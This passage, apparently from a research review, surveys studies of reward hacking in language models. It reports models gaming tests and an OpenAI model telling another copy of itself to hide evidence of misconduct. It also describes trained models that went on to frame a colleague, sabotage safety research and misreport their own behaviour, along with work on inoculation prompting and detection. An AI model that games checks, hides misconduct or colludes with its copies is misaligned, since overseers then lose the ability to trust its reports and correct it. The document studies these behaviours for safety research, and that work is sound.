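The problem has not gone away with newer models. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated:

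| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR cautioned that the wording of a task and the prompts around it can affect how much a model cheats.

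The report also says that OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents, and said it might worry more about a later model that showed far fewer of them. A developer that penalises every case of gaming it detects may teach a model to avoid detection.

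### What models learn from gaming

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to game tasks can change how a model behaves elsewhere. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that could be gamed and that Anthropic had used in real training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to game these tasks also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research. In the experiments on warmth and insecure code, too, training on one kind of behavior affected others.

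The Anthropic team largely prevented this by stating in the training prompt that gaming was acceptable. The model still learned to game, but its behavior didn't become worse in general. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 programming problems with faulty tests, and hints about how to pass them. By the end of training, the models that had learned to game the tests did so nearly 100% of the time. The researchers measured misconduct with a combined score, which included a test of whether the model would frame a human colleague to expand its own role. Without permission to game, the models scored from 0.25 to 0.36, where higher is worse. With permission, they scored very close to models that had never learned to game.

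Gaming alone can't explain this difference, because both groups gamed. Permission could matter if, for example, a model can imitate both a cooperative assistant and an untrustworthy one. Suppose that without permission, the cooperative one would game a task 5% of the time and the untrustworthy one 90%. A gamed answer would then be strong evidence of the untrustworthy one, which is 18 times as likely to produce it. With permission, both would game 90% of the time, so a gamed answer would be no evidence for either. Training strengthens whatever makes the rewarded answers more likely, though it doesn't calculate these odds explicitly. If something like this happens, what a model learns from an action depends partly on how it interprets the action.

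Jose and Stastny tested this explanation by changing the model's apparent beliefs before the reinforcement training. They trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented gaming as a way to help developers find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of gaming, defended it in debate and approved of its own gamed answers. But when it learned to game, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, worse than without the documents. So what a model says about an action is an unreliable guide to what it will learn from taking that action. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between gaming and misconduct. They tested only one model and used far less text than a developer would.

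*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a rival explanation, in which the model learns to misbehave only when it sees the special prompt giving permission, which ordinary users never send. Under the first explanation, the model has learned that gaming is innocent when permitted, so if someone does send the prompt, it should game the task but otherwise behave well. Under the rival explanation, the prompt may bring back the general misconduct too.

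Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that the permission could trigger misconduct in models trained to imitate bad examples. Prompts with a similar form but the opposite meaning could also trigger it, which is hard to explain if the models had understood the permission. They also revisited the earlier control experiment, in which users asked for insecure code for a class. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on those examples became hostile after all when a question mentioned an educational purpose. The effect was weaker when models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning. Both are closer to Anthropic's method, so triggers may explain less of Anthropic's result.

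The spread is also less reliable than the original study suggests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with other open models, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* notes in its summary that these models consistently learned to game the reward, but only some became worse in general. Permission to game brought no measurable benefit, although Golechha and colleagues agreed there was too little misconduct to conclude much from this.

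### Does the model care what people meant?

METR concluded that o3 understood what users wanted but seemed "misaligned with the user's goals". METR's five counts fit a model that doesn't care at all about users' intentions, but the ImpossibleBench results don't. Making those intentions clearer would never change such a model's conduct, whereas GPT-5 passed 92% of the short problems under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones. Some of that 92% reflects a muddled request, since the loosest instructions were both to follow the specification and to pass every test, but complete indifference is still a poor description of GPT-5.

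Training that rewards scores could produce a weaker form of indifference, in which a model gives some weight to what was meant but often gives more to its score. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings where they could game the task. One setting, similar to the essay assistant's, tested whether a customer-service model treated people differently depending on how they were likely to rate it.

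Across four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement training for reasoning, gaming was between 32% and 170% more frequent after the training. It rose by an average of 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others, which is consistent with models having learned it from programming tasks. Telling models not to use a particular exploit usually reduced gaming but didn't end it.

The earlier models were also less capable, and sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to game it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the increase came from rewarded gaming and how much from a general style of reasoning.

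A model can learn a habit that training rewards without coming to value scores. METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score on METR's tests, so any gaming there must carry over from training. On one task, o3 often searched for leaked answers that didn't exist. That looks more like a habit than an attempt to score well, though a model that wanted a high score might also search in the wrong place.

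### What the "no" is evidence of

When o3 said that its plan went against the user's intention, it could already read the plan, and any competent reader could have given the same answer. The ten answers show that o3 could recognise the conflict, but not that it had done so while planning.

Models' descriptions of themselves are weak evidence of how they behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict how often they would misbehave in various situations, then compared the predictions with what the models did. For reward hacking, the correlation was 0.02. Using the average behavior of the other models as the prediction gave a correlation of 0.89. Reward hacking varied mostly with the situation and little from model to model, so self-knowledge could add little. But the models also did badly at predicting the pattern they shared. Asking them about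 AI agents in general, instead of themselves, raised the correlation to 0.25.

Blandfort and Pawar asked models for predictions from a short description, which is harder than judging a finished plan. Their results are a good reason to distrust a model's promise not to cheat, but a weaker reason to distrust o3's answer about a plan it could see.

Training can also make a model better at following rules but worse at stating them. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), training raised a model's compliance with certain rules from 4% to 90%, while its score for stating those rules fell from 0.48 to 0.16 on a five-point scale.

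OpenAI ran a METR-designed classifier over o3's private reasoning on 2,752 earlier requests and sent METR the 15 cases it rated most suspicious. METR confirmed that o3 had reasoned about gaming in these cases, much as it later described in its answers. So o3 planned the gaming, but a model can plan to exploit a scorer without considering whether the user would object. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at concealment are better evidence that a model expected objections, because it would have little reason to hide conduct that it expected people to accept.

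### Separating the explanations

Indifference and training for scores can both be true explanations, since training could have made the score matter more than the request. Whether the model considered the request at all is a separate question. Testers could examine each influence by changing one thing at a time.

Researchers could measure the effect of intention by varying how clearly they describe the user's wishes while keeping the scoring and available commands the same. They could measure the effect of the score by keeping the wishes fixed and telling the model that nobody will record the result. If gaming then stopped, the model was probably pursuing the score, but if it continued, habit would be the better explanation. Hiding the tests wouldn't be enough to distinguish these explanations. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding them nearly eliminated gaming, but it also removed most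 of the opportunity to game.

Testers could check whether a model overlooks the user's intention by asking it to state that intention before it starts work. A comparison group would answer an equally long question about something else, since any question might hint that somebody is watching. If gaming fell only in the group asked about intention, the models probably hadn't been considering it. METR's request to use only intended methods was a crude version of this reminder, and o3 still planned to game the task in 19 of 20 runs. Forgetting what the user wanted is therefore unlikely to explain the gaming, at least on that task.

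A model could still state the intention as a formality, so it would help to examine its internal activity as well. *U-Space* (2026) describes a measure that separated gamed answers from honest ones in the internal activity of three models, including for kinds of gaming not used to develop it. But the measure was taken at the end of the answer and, according to the study, "does not surface an intent to cheat". Researchers would learn more by looking for signs that a model recognises a conflict with the user's wishes before it acts. They could then strengthen that activity, as they do with persona vectors. If gaming fell while the model's skill at the task stayed the same, the recognition had been present but too weak to guide the model.
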